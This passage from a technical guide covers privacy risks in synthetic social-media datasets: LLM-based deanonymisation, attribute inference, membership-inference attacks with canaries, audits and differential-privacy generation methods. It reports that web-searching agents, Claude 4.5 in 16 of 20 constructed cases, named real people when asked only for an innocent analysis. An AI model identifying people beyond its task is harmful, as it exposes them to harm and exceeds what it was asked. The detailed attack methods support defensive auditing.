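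The method reduced the risk but did not remove it. In a test with 250 Reddit users, the attacker was given one set of synthetic posts based on an account and tried to find the other set based on the same account. With one post per set, the attacker's top eight guesses included the right account 2.9% of the time, which is no better than chance. In a similar test on blogs with 16 posts per set, they included it 61.4% of the time, compared with 83.6% and 94.0% for two earlier rewriting tools.

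Those tests link synthetic posts only to other synthetic posts, so a success does not identify a real person. Ma and colleagues came closer to identifying real people by trying to match synthetic tweets modelled on 500 journalists to the journalists' real newspaper articles. The attacker's first guess was right for 1.2% to 2.2% of the journalists, compared with 0.2% by chance. This is only partly reassuring, because people write articles and tweets very differently, and an attacker who had the journalists' real tweets would probably do better.

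Ma and colleagues acknowledge that making accounts resemble each other may lead an attacker to link a synthetic account to the wrong person. If the posts are about drug use or protest, a mistaken match can harm someone whose own posts were never in the dataset. A good test therefore records whom the attacker wrongly names and whether the same people keep coming up.

### Matching people by what they say

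Changing a post's style can leave identifying details in its content. A model told to write like Hemingway might turn the farrier's post into "He shod the horses in Brackwater and there was no one else to do it. She left in April. The rent was two months late." The classifier might well fail to link this version to the farrier, but a reader in Brackwater would still recognise him because the post describes him as the only farrier there.

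Attackers can now use language models to exploit such content on a large scale. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) linked pseudonymous accounts to named people and to each other. Broadly, a model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, software shortlists accounts with similar summaries, and a model compares these and estimates how likely a match is. If no match looks convincing, the attacker makes no guess.

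Because the attacker may decline to guess, a single accuracy figure is not enough. Precision is the share of guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all matchable people the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose a dataset draws on 1,000 matchable people, and an attacker names 100 of them, 90 correctly. The precision is 90% and the recall 9%. Low recall can still be serious when precision is high, because the attacker can trust the guesses.

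Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. They found 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches they made were correct. An older method that compared lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. In another experiment, they split Reddit users' histories into two parts at least a year apart and tried to match 5,000 earlier parts to the right later parts among 10,000. They matched about a third at 99% precision.

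They had less success when people revealed little. When the only information was which films Reddit users had discussed and their opinions of those films, recall at 90% precision was 8.5%. Recall ranged from 3.1% for users who had mentioned just one film in both sets of posts to 48.1% for those with ten or more in common.

The recall figures probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles themselves, so they had no reason to hide details about their work. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues argue that the precision figures should hold up better, because there is no reason to expect a cautious attacker to make more false matches among ordinary users.

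AI agents that can search the web do not need a list of candidates. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They excluded histories in which people searched for their own names, and chose ones with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. In separate tests on constructed cases, they found that agents often named the person even when asked only for an innocent analysis that did not require a name. Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 cases. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so an attacker today would probably do at least as well.

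Apart from the constructed cases, all of this work used records of real people's behaviour, and neither team tested synthetic posts modelled on real ones. The implications for such posts depend mainly on how they are generated. If a model rewrote each person's posts but kept the facts and left them grouped under a pseudonym, a summary of the synthetic account would closely resemble one of the real account, and there is little reason to expect the attack to fail. If the model blended several people's posts or changed their jobs and towns, the summary would not describe any one person, and the attacker would either make no match or, worse, match it to a stranger. Leaving the posts unlinked also helps, although a single post is enough to identify someone if it contains a unique detail, such as being the only farrier in a named town.

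A team can test its own dataset by adapting the split-history experiment. It divides each source user's posts into two parts, generates synthetic posts from one part, and has a language model try to match them to the same user's other part, with all the users as candidates. The team already knows the correct matches, so it does not have to look up anyone's real name.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) tests how much an attacker who knows only a few facts about a person can learn from text after software has removed personal details. The attacker uses those facts to retrieve the best-matching document, then sees what else it reveals. For example, a customer who knew about a farrier's divorce would find the farrier's post and learn about a debt. The same test would work on synthetic posts, and it measures the harm more directly than a similarity score does.

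*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) uses a matching test to decide how to handle each document. The audit simulates an attacker and produces a shortlist of people that contains the right person with a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%. If the list has only three people, the publisher withholds the document or removes more detail. The paper uses medical summaries as its example, but a team could treat posts the same way. The confidence level holds on average across documents, and only for the attacker and the list of candidates in the audit. A better-informed attacker could produce a shorter list.

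### Inferring facts about the writer

A post can also reveal things its writer never stated. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could infer with high accuracy Reddit users' location, occupation and income from what they wrote. The models used the same clues a skilled investigator would notice, at a fraction of the cost.

*GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a system that infers eight attributes, including age, income and occupation, from a person's posts. It was right 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, the set of comments by invented users, and 84.6% of the time on PANDORA, a collection of real Reddit comments. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek were about equally good at inferring people's broad occupational group from 50 tweets, but both did worse when choosing among narrower groups.

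Synthetic versions can remove many of these clues. Chim and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a tweet author's race and a Yelp reviewer's gender. The classifiers were right for 88% of the original tweets and 91% of the original reviews. After a Llama 2 model paraphrased the texts, accuracy fell to 54–57% for tweets and 60–62% for reviews. Guessing between the two possible answers in each case would give 50%. The rule-based edits reduced accuracy for race to 66% but left gender as easy to predict as before. A method that hides one attribute may therefore not hide another, so a team has to test each one it is worried about.

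Those classifiers relied largely on how people write, so the results provide little evidence about facts that a paraphrase preserves. A model given "shoeing horses round Brackwater" will still infer the writer's occupation and town. To test this, a team can have a language model infer attributes from each synthetic post and compare them with what the real posts reveal about the source user. An inference that is true only of the invented narrator doesn't expose anyone. For example, if the prompt changed a 19-year-old into a 34-year-old, a guess of 34 is correct for the synthetic post but doesn't reveal the source user's age.

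Some correct inferences narrow the search for a person far more than others, so counting them is not enough. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for anonymisation tools, points out that an exact date of birth narrows the search much more than gender does, and living in Rhode Island more than living in California. A tool that removed a thousand mentions of large cities but missed one of Brackwater would leave the farrier exposed despite its excellent success rate.

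*GraphProfiler* identifies the posts behind more than 98% of its inferences, and removing those posts reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. A team could use a similar tool to find the few synthetic posts that give someone away. In a set of complaints about rent, for example, the team could change "farrier" to "self-employed tradesperson" in those posts and leave the rest as they are.

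## Testing whether someone's posts were used to make the dataset

Membership in a dataset about addiction is itself sensitive. Suppose the forum for nurses with addictions has closed, and only the Finnish team's synthetic posts are still public. A hospital manager has a copy of a complaint about night shifts that a nurse sent to colleagues, and suspects that the nurse also posted it on the forum. If a membership inference attack shows that the team used this text, the manager learns that the nurse was on the forum, even though the complaint does not mention addiction.

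An attacker can do this kind of damage only if they already have the text, or something close to it, and the dataset's topic reveals a fact they did not know. Someone who had copied the post from the forum would learn nothing from finding out that it was used to make the dataset, unless the team had selected posts by a hidden criterion, such as a clinician's judgement that the writer had relapsed.

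Testing whether someone's posts were used is worthwhile even when revealing this would be harmless, because the test is a general measure of leakage. If a dataset would look much the same with or without the nurse's post, it cannot reveal much about what she wrote in it. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, therefore treat protection against membership inference as also protecting against more damaging attacks, such as reconstructing a post. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, describe the benefit of this protection as plausible deniability. The nurse would still be exposed to conclusions that hold for nurses in general, because those do not depend on her post.

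### An attack that needs only the released text

Meeus and colleagues tested what an attacker can learn from synthetic text without access to the model that wrote it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on excerpts from film reviews and separately on news articles. They then used prompts such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:" to make the fine-tuned models write as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. Neither dataset comes from social media, though the review excerpts are short and informal.

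The test used 1,000 canaries, which are artificial records that a tester plants in the source data, so that the attacker's answers could be checked. About half of them appeared in the training data 12 times each, and the rest were left out. The attacker saw the synthetic text and one canary at a time, and had to work out whether that canary was in the training data.

The most successful attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text. It uses the counts to estimate how likely each word of the canary is to follow the one before:

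probability = (number of times the pair occurs + 1) ÷ (number of times the first word occurs + V)

V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. The attacker multiplies these probabilities to score the whole canary. Adding 1 to each count (smoothing) prevents a single missing pair from reducing the score to zero.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether "farrier owes rent" was a source post. The released file contains three posts: "farrier owes money", "nurse owes rent" and "nurse pays rent". A comparison file, generated by a model that was never given the post, contains "nurse owes money", "nurse owes rent" and "farrier pays rent". Both files use the same six words.

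| | Released file | Comparison file |
|---|---|---|
| "farrier owes" | (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 6) = 2/7 | (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 6) = 1/7 |
| "owes rent" | (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 6) = 1/4 | (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 6) = 1/4 |
| Whole post | 1/14 | 1/28 |

The complete post appears in neither file, but the released file makes it twice as probable.

A high score alone is weak evidence, because common phrases score high in any file. The attacker therefore trains several reference models, half with the canary and half without, and generates a synthetic file from each. The final score is the released file's score divided by the average of the reference files' scores. If two reference files score 1/14 and 1/28, the average is 3/56. The released file above, which scored 1/14, then gets a final score of 1.33, while a file that scored 1/28 would get 0.67. Meeus and colleagues used four reference models.

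They also tried a similarity attack, which finds the 25 synthetic texts most similar to the canary and averages their similarity. One version measures similarity by the words the texts share, and another by comparing vectors that represent their meaning.

Meeus and colleagues summarise their results as an AUC of up to 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. At 0.71, the attack would pick the right film-review canary about 71 times in 100 when given one that was in the training data and one that was not. In the detailed results, the AUC reaches 0.74 for film reviews and 0.68 for news when the canaries are ordinary records from the same collections.

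All these figures come from the word-pair attack. The similarity attacks scored only 0.51 to 0.60, so a team that looks only for close matches could miss most of this kind of leakage. In a later test with 50-word canaries, about 30 of a canary's word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text if the canary had been in the training data, and 28 if it had not. Most of its four-word sequences appeared in neither case. The attack also worked better when the model generated more synthetic text, which is a reason not to publish more posts than researchers need.

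### How to plant a canary that leaves a trace

Someone who has the fine-tuned model can directly measure the probability it assigns to the exact canary. In the same tests, this attack had an AUC of 0.91 to nearly 1. Someone who has only the synthetic text depends on what the model happened to write, and most of what a model memorises never comes out in response to an ordinary prompt. For film reviews, a canary that occurred 16 times in the training data was about as exposed through the synthetic text as one that occurred twice was through the model. This eightfold difference was nearer sixteenfold when the attacker could tolerate very few false alarms. A team should therefore think hard before publishing its fine-tuned model along with the synthetic posts.

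Testers traditionally used very odd canaries, such as strings of random words, because models memorise surprising text especially well. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that odder canaries were easier to detect through the model. Through the synthetic text, detection improved at first as the canaries got odder, then fell almost to guesswork. A model prompted for a positive film review writes something like a film review, which is unlikely to begin or continue with a string of random words.

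Their solution was a canary that starts like a real record and ends strangely. The model often writes ordinary openings, and when one matches the canary's, the model is more likely to continue with the memorised ending. In one test, they kept the canaries equally surprising overall and varied the length of the ordinary opening. On film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 with no ordinary opening, 0.76 with one of 30 words, and 0.74 for canaries that were ordinary throughout. On news, the best result was 0.72 with a 20-word opening, but a 10-word opening did worse than none, so the advantage is real but fairly small. If the same is true of real posts, the most exposed source users may be those whose posts start with a stock phrase and continue with something peculiar to them.

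Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, developed a much stronger attack. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 model on emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries planted in them, and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails and checked whether it assigned higher probability to the planted canaries than to 3,000 similar ones they had left out. Training a second model combines many faint traces, including changes in topic that counting word pairs would miss.

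This attack far outperformed the word-pair attack on every type of canary. When given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of some canaries, the second model could produce the next ten, or something close, even though it had trained only on synthetic emails. But access to the original model still gave an attacker a large advantage.

Mitchell and colleagues made their canaries by asking a model for a typical company email while making its word choice much more random than usual. The most random canaries looked almost like gibberish but were the easiest to detect, which seems to contradict the finding about odd canaries. The attack partly explains the difference, because the canaries with ordinary openings still did better when Mitchell and colleagues used word pairs. Completely random tokens left the least trace even in the stronger test. A tester should therefore choose the canaries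 and the attack together.

The model learns from canaries as well as from the real posts, so they can make the synthetic data less realistic. In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, the more random canaries made the synthetic emails less like real ones. Canaries made up about 6% of the training data in their main tests. They used that many to get clear measurements, and suggest that a real project might use fewer. They recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model, because a separate test run would examine different synthetic posts from the ones the team publishes.

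### Tests on real social media posts

Canaries are artificial texts that testers usually repeat many times. Few people publish the same post that often, so Sun and colleagues tested real records that each occurred once. One of their collections, PsyTAR, contains about 5,100 short social media posts about drug side effects.

They fine-tuned a small Llama model without formal privacy protection and focused on two kinds of unusual post. For posts with unusual content, the best attack had an AUC of 0.80 and found 53% of the members while wrongly flagging no more than 5% of non-members. For posts with rare combinations of labels, the AUC was 0.86 and the attack found 59%. An attacker with only the released file would still have found 46% and 49%. That weakens the objection that such tests only work because they give the attacker unrealistic knowledge, though the objection is fair for the reference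 models that Meeus and colleagues trained on the private data.

Single posts leaked more than canaries repeated 12 times, probably because the collection was much smaller than the film reviews and each post had more influence on the model. Sun and colleagues also tried 32 ways of measuring traces and reported whichever turned out to work best. That may have inflated the result but does not fully explain it, because an attack that had to choose its measures in advance still reached 0.76 to 0.79 on the collections that leaked most.

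Choosing the best measure after seeing the results matters more for the weaker results. Two methods that leave the model unchanged had best AUCs of 0.60 and 0.64 on the PsyTAR posts with unusual content. Each AUC is based on 100 synthetic datasets, so the best of 32 measures could have an AUC near 0.6 largely by luck.

An average can also understate the risk to the people most exposed. In a collection of EU legal documents, Sun and colleagues found 50% of the unusual members but only 12% of randomly chosen ones, with the same 5% limit on false alarms. But neither a record's length nor how unusual it was reliably predicted which individual records would leak. The groups had at most 71 records, so the study could have missed moderate effects. Still, removing the strangest posts beforehand may not make a dataset safe.

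### Holding back some of the posts

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that needs neither canaries nor reference models. First, the team making the dataset randomly divides its source users into two groups. It generates the synthetic dataset from one group's posts and holds back the other group's. It then lists details that are rare across both groups' posts, such as a telephone number that belongs to only one user, and counts how many from each group appear in the synthetic posts.

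Some details from held-back records will appear in the synthetic text even though the generator never received them. Amin and colleagues call these phantom disclosures. A model that has learned a local area code may produce a real phone number by accident, or its original training data may have included the post from the web. *Framework for Privacy-Preserving Synthesis of Textual Data* (Stomakhin, 2025) makes the same distinction between memorising a passage and generating it from general patterns. In one test on invented financial documents, 763 rare identifiers appeared in the synthetic text, but 271 of them belonged to held-back records, so counting all 763 as leaks would have greatly exaggerated the problem.

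If the generator learned nothing about individuals, each match is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. Under Amin and colleagues' test, if 40 matches came from 40 different users, 28 or more from the group used for generation would count as evidence of leakage, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. But if the 40 matches came from four users with ten each, even 40 out of 40 would not be enough. Each user counts as one coin toss, and the chance of four heads in a row is 1 in 16, which is above 5%.

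This explains an odd result from their tests on real comments from the New York Times website. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the comments one by one, under instructions not to repeat exact sentences or include personal identifiers. The team then searched for rare sequences of 11 to 20 words. Of 1,368 matches, 1,358 came from comments the model had rewritten, yet the test found no significant leakage. The sequences overlap, so one copied passage of 20 words counts as 55 matches, and a few long passages can account for most of the total. The test is conservative. Someone should still read the matches, because a copied passage is a problem even when the test result isn't significant.

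Amin and colleagues also took the 5% of records least like any others and measured how close each was in meaning to its nearest synthetic text. This distinguished members from non-members with an AUC of 0.93 for the comments and 0.86 for real tweets that Gemini had rewritten in the same way. The canary method of Meeus and colleagues scored 0.51 on both. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first test targeted unusual real records and the second targeted planted ones. A plausible reason for such a large gap is that a rewrite changes many of the word pairs but keeps the story. One rewritten tweet, for example, describes someone who is 14 kilograms too heavy and 8 centimetres too tall for a ride at Alton Towers, a British theme park.

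These results apply to datasets made by rewriting each post. When Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a model, comparing meanings worked little better than guessing, and matching word sequences worked better on two of three collections. They did not try this on real social media posts. A team that rewrites posts should therefore compare meanings, while one that fine-tunes a model should at least count word pairs and preferably train an attack model, as Mitchell and colleagues did. Ma and Rajtmajer, who usually had fewer than 2,000 synthetic posts, trained their test model on them for five passes to give it a realistic chance of memorising them.

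Holding posts back leaves fewer to generate from, but the held-back group does not have to be half. All of a user's posts must go in the same group. If the farrier had written about Brackwater in both groups, a leak from the posts used for generation would look like a phantom disclosure from the held-back posts.

### From a flagged post to a probability

An attacker who flags posts as members, meaning posts used to make the dataset, may be wrong about most of them. How often the attacker is wrong depends on the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack flags), the false-positive rate (the share of non-members it flags), and the base rate (the share of candidate posts that were members).

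Suppose an attacker has one post from each of 10,000 nurses, and the team used 100 of these posts. In the best film-review test by Meeus and colleagues, one setting of the attack flagged 41% of members and 10% of non-members. At those rates, it would flag 41 of the 100 posts the team used and 990 of the other 9,900, so only 4% of the flagged posts would be members. If the team had used 5,000 of the posts, it would flag 2,050 members and 500 non-members, and 80% of the flags would be right.

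The general formula is:

chance that a flagged post was used = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ (true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies it to three results. The two for film reviews come from the same attack with different cut-offs.

| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | 1% were members | 10% were members | 50% were members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
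| Film reviews, loose cut-off | 41% | 10% | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| Film reviews, strict cut-off | 6.9% | 1% | 7% | 43% | 87% |
| PsyTAR, posts with rare labels | 59% | 5% | 11% | 57% | 92% |

The last three columns give the chance that a flagged post was a member. The strict cut-off makes each flag more reliable but misses 93% of members, so it would be of little use to the manager who wants to know about one particular nurse.

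Several posts by the same person can provide much stronger evidence than one. With the PsyTAR rates and a base rate of 1%, a second flagged post would raise the chance that the person's posts were used from 11% to 58%. This assumes that the team used either all of a person's posts or none, and that the attack's errors on the two posts are independent. One person's posts tend to be alike, so the errors would probably be correlated and the true figure would be lower.

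What the attacker already knows can matter more than the attack. The manager already has a particular nurse in mind, and a strong suspicion works like a high base rate. The team can also reveal membership in its own publications. If it reports using every post on the forum from 2023 to 2025, anyone known to have posted there in those years was included, and no attack is necessary. The team can preserve some doubt by using a random sample of members and keeping the selection secret.

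In the example with 100 members, the test would wrongly flag 990 nurses, casting suspicion on people whose posts the team never used. The team could hardly clear them without revealing who was in the dataset.

### What an audit can prove

Auditing a dataset by attacking it gives only a lower bound on leakage. The dataset leaks at least as much as the attack detected, but a different attack, or the same attack on other records, might detect more, even if the first attack found nothing. An upper bound has to come from the way the team generates the posts, as it does with differential privacy.

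A clean test result can be misleading. In the tests on rewritten tweets, a team that ran only the canary test would have missed the leakage found by comparing meanings. Mitchell and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model with very little privacy noise and attacked it directly. Their own canaries revealed worrying leakage, but the model would have passed a test using any of the older types they tried. They say a clean audit is necessary but often not sufficient for considering a model private.

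Amin and colleagues argue that a failure to find leakage is informative when the audit finds few actual disclosures and covers the kinds the team is worried about. Stomakhin adds that realistic attackers often know only a few individuals and some general statistics, so a test against a much better-informed attacker may overstate the everyday risk. That argument is reasonable for a dataset about film or sport, but weaker for the addiction forum, where a colleague or former partner may know a great deal about one member.

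An audit can also disprove a company's claim that its generator meets a mathematical privacy guarantee. If the audit detects more leakage than the guarantee allows, either the guarantee or the software is wrong. A clean audit does not prove that the guarantee holds, so a team that publishes one should name the attacks it ran, the records it tested and the false-positive rate it used, and should not claim that the dataset contains no trace of its source users.

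## Generating posts with a differential privacy guarantee

Unlike an audit, differential privacy limits how much a dataset can leak, whatever the attacker knows or tries. The generating procedure adds randomness whenever it uses the source posts, so that the published dataset would have been almost as likely with any one record missing. (European regulators make a similar with-and-without comparison when they judge anonymity.)

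### What epsilon and delta mean

Let M be the generating procedure, D the source data, and D′ the same data with one record added or removed. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance, δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection.

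Suppose S contains every synthetic dataset that mentions a farrier in Brackwater. Without the farrier's post in the training data, the model might invent such a person in one run out of 1,000. Ignoring delta, including the post can raise that rate to at most 2.7 runs in 1,000 at epsilon 1, and 20 in 1,000 at epsilon 3. At epsilon 8 the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the farrier could appear in every run without violating the definition.

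Delta has to be very small. A procedure that published one source post in full, chosen at random from 10,000, would satisfy the definition with a delta of 1 in 10,000. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide written mostly by Google researchers, therefore suggests a delta below 1/n, where n is the number of records, such as 1/n^1.1. For 10,000 records, that is about 1 in 25,000.

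Epsilon also limits how certain an attacker can become that a record was in the source data. With delta ignored, an attacker who starts at even odds can reach a certainty of at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε). The limit is lower for an attacker who starts with a weaker suspicion:

| Epsilon | Limit when starting at 50% | Limit when starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

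These figures are upper limits, and the noise that most methods use allows attackers much less. In SYNTHIA's interview *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, Bogdan Kulynych and Jean Louis Raisaro, researchers at Lausanne University Hospital, describe a case in which the standard conversion from epsilon gave a maximum risk of 99%, while their own analysis of the same noise gave 26%. The lower figure is still a proven limit, so a team should calculate the risk from the noise it added as well as reporting epsilon. The interview also mentions tests in which an epsilon as high as 100 often protected against practical attacks, but this is weaker reassurance because a better attack might succeed.

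### Protecting one post or all of a user's posts

The definition protects one record, and the team decides what counts as a record. Many papers on synthetic text treat each text as a record without discussing the choice. On social media, where one person may write hundreds of posts, this choice can matter more than the value of epsilon.

Suppose the farrier wrote 50 posts, 30 of which mention Brackwater. With post-level protection at epsilon 1, removing any one post would barely change the output. But removing one that mentions Brackwater would leave 29 others, and the model could still learn the town's name from them. Because the epsilons add up, the guarantee for all 50 posts together is only epsilon 50, which is too weak to keep an attacker's certainty meaningfully below 100%.

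User-level protection limits how much the output can differ with and without everything the farrier wrote. The simplest way to get it is to keep one post per user, which makes the two kinds of protection the same but would discard 49 of the farrier's posts. Keeping five posts would require an epsilon of 0.2 per post for a total of 1. Keeping all 50 would require 0.02 per post, and the noise needed for that would leave the output with little use.

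Fine-tuning offers a better option, because more exact calculations show that a team can often keep several posts per user with little or no extra noise. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest capping each user at the median number of posts and adjusting from there. If the median were four, the farrier would lose 46 posts, but people who post constantly would also dominate the dataset less.

A user usually means an account, so someone with two accounts gets a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 2 instead of 1. Posts that concern several people are harder to handle. For example, a nurse's post about a colleague's relapse counts only as the nurse's unless the team also assigns it to the colleague.

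### Fine-tuning with clipped and noisy gradients

Ordinary fine-tuning calculates a gradient for each post, which is a list of small changes to the model's internal numbers that would make the post more probable. It averages the gradients over a batch of posts and changes the model accordingly. The private version, called DP-SGD, limits and blurs what each post contributes:

1. Draw a random batch of posts and calculate a separate gradient for each.
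2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to that length.
4. Divide by the batch size, change the model by the result, and start again with a new batch.

Suppose the maximum length is 1 and the noise typically shifts each of the model's numbers by about 1. If 400 posts about unpaid rent each raise the same number by 0.1, the total change of 40 far exceeds the noise. The farrier's post can change a number by at most 1, so the noise hides its effect. The model learns that people on the forum fall behind on rent, but probably not that one of them is a farrier in Brackwater.

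Each training round uses up some of the privacy budget, and software tracks the total. Once training ends, the team can generate any number of posts without using more of the budget, because further processing of a protected output doesn't weaken the guarantee unless that processing uses the source posts again.

Fine-tuning a model with differential privacy requires access to its weights, which rules out most commercial models. It also takes far more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the software must clip each post's gradient separately and use large batches. Training only a small set of added weights reduces the computation and often improves the text.

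With enough data, fine-tuning gives the best results, even for language unlike what the model has seen. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend it for more than 10,000 records and advise against it below 5,000. With user-level protection, these thresholds apply to users rather than records, so the Finnish team's forum of 4,000 nurses would be too small. If there is too little data or epsilon is too small, the noise hides the patterns the posts share and the model writes nonsense.

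### Letting private posts vote

In the voting method, known as private evolution, the model that writes the posts is never given a real one. It receives a general request, such as one for posts by people with money problems, and writes a large set of candidates. The team converts the candidates and the real posts into vectors that represent their meaning. Each real post counts as a vote for the candidate closest to it, and the team adds noise to the vote counts. The team keeps the candidates with the most votes, has the model write variations on them, and repeats the vote.

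The farrier's post might count as a vote for a candidate post about a self-employed plumber who owes rent. The noise hides whether that candidate's total includes this vote. For user-level protection, the team can scale down the votes from someone with 50 posts so that together they have no more influence than a single vote.

This route works with any model that accepts prompts, including commercial ones, and the provider never receives the source posts. The team should create the vectors on its own computers, since using an outside service for that step would reveal the posts to that service. The main drawbacks are the repeated requests to the model and the work of writing good prompts. If the posts stay on users' devices, those users must also take part in every round, as *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) points out.

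Voting suits small collections and strict guarantees. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, it is the only one of the three routes that can work with fewer than 1,000 records. But the real posts are used only to select among texts the model generates. If nurses on the forum use their own slang for stolen medication and it was not in the model's training data, no candidate will contain it. The team could put the slang in the prompt, but if they learned it by reading the posts, the prompt would contain private information that the guarantee does not cover.

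The number of candidates also affects how much the noise distorts their ranking. In tests by Ma and Rajtmajer, the noise at epsilon 1 had a standard deviation of about 3.7 votes. If 4,000 posts vote on 100 candidates, the average candidate gets 40 votes and the noise has little effect on the ranking. With 2,000 candidates, the average falls to two votes and the ranking is mostly chance.

### Combining predictions while the text is being written

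The remaining method adds the noise while the model writes. The team puts different source posts into many separate prompts, each asking for a similar text. For each prompt, the model calculates how likely each token is to come next. The software limits each prompt's influence on the result, combines the predictions, and picks a token with some randomness. It adds that token to all the prompts and repeats until the post is finished.

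If most of the prompts lead the model to predict "rent" after "two months behind on", the farrier's prompt has little effect on the choice of word. If only the farrier's prompt leads it to predict "Brackwater", that word is unlikely to be chosen. For user-level protection, all of a person's posts must be in the same prompt.

The software needs the model's probabilities for every token, which usually means running an open-weight model. The first results come quickly because no training is necessary, but every prompt has to run for each token generated, and each token uses more of the privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that 1,000 source texts yield about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each, at an epsilon of 10. If only the total length matters, the same budget would allow about 250 posts of 20 tokens. These amounts are enough to give a model some examples to imitate, but rarely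 enough for a dataset.

Some versions use less of the privacy budget by also predicting the next token with a model that has had no access to private posts. If the two predictions agree, the software takes that model's prediction, which uses little of the budget. This works well for stock phrases but less well for the unusual wording that a researcher may want to preserve.

Several newer methods keep privacy loss from rising by measuring the source posts once, adding noise to that measurement, and using it to guide a model. EPSVec, for example, calculates how private texts differ from ordinary ones in the model's internal representations, and shifts those representations in that direction as the model writes. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) adds noise to vectors that represent the posts' meaning, then uses them to steer a diffusion model, which writes by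 gradually turning masked or random text into readable text. On two datasets, this method gave better results than both voting and noisy fine-tuning, and was much faster than voting.

### How useful the protected posts are

*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods on nine datasets, including the PsyTAR posts about drug side effects. It trained classifiers on synthetic posts and tested how well they labelled real ones. The table gives the strongest classifier's F1 scores out of 100. For every method except the diffusion one, these are the results with a small Llama model. A classifier trained on real posts scored 82.1, and always choosing the most common label scored 41.8.

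| Method | No privacy noise | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning | 71.3 | 43.1 | 41.5 | 37.9 |
| Noisy training of a diffusion model | 65.9 | 22.7 | 26.3 | Unusable |
| Voting | 67.8 | 61.3 | 55.0 | 43.4 |
| EPSVec | 50.1 | 51.5 | 45.9 | 42.0 |

With privacy noise, the fine-tuned model's posts were almost useless for this task. This is consistent with the advice on dataset size, since PsyTAR has only about 5,100 posts. Posts generated by voting did much better, but still scored about 20 points below real data at epsilon 4.

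The methods ranked differently when Sun and colleagues measured how closely the synthetic collection as a whole resembled the real one. On a scale where two samples of real posts scored 0.99, noisy fine-tuning scored between 0.34 and 0.42, while voting scored 0.02 in most settings. A team that wants to train a classifier might choose voting, but those posts would be of little use to someone studying how patients write. No method was best on every dataset, so it is worth trying more than one on public data first.

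*Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports that noise can also damage the language itself, a problem earlier evaluations largely ignored. For instance, texts generated with differential privacy tend to be shorter than real ones. Sun and colleagues recovered some quality by generating more texts than they needed and discarding the worst. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee as long as the filter does not use the source posts.

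### What the guarantee covers in "Private Seeds, Public LLMs"

In April 2026, Ma and Rajtmajer published far better results on their dataset of Reddit posts about financial hardship. Their method, described earlier, summarises each post and writes a new one from the summary, with an adjustable epsilon. The figures below show how many next words a small model predicted correctly after training on the synthetic posts.

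| Model | Method | No privacy noise | Epsilon 4 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Noisy fine-tuning | 24.4% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | Summary, then new post | 35.9% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Phi-4 | Voting | 29.4% | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| Phi-4 | Summary, then new post | 33.2% | 29.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Voting | 19.9% | 32.2% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Summary, then new post | 32.8% | 24.6% | 24.6% |

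With GPT-2, the summary method seems to provide strong privacy with almost no downside, but its epsilon covers only the final step, choosing one of five summaries. For each real post, a model writes a pool of summaries, and the procedure keeps the best five. It scores these from 0 to 1 by how close they are in meaning to the original, adds noise to the scores, and picks the summary with the highest noisy score.

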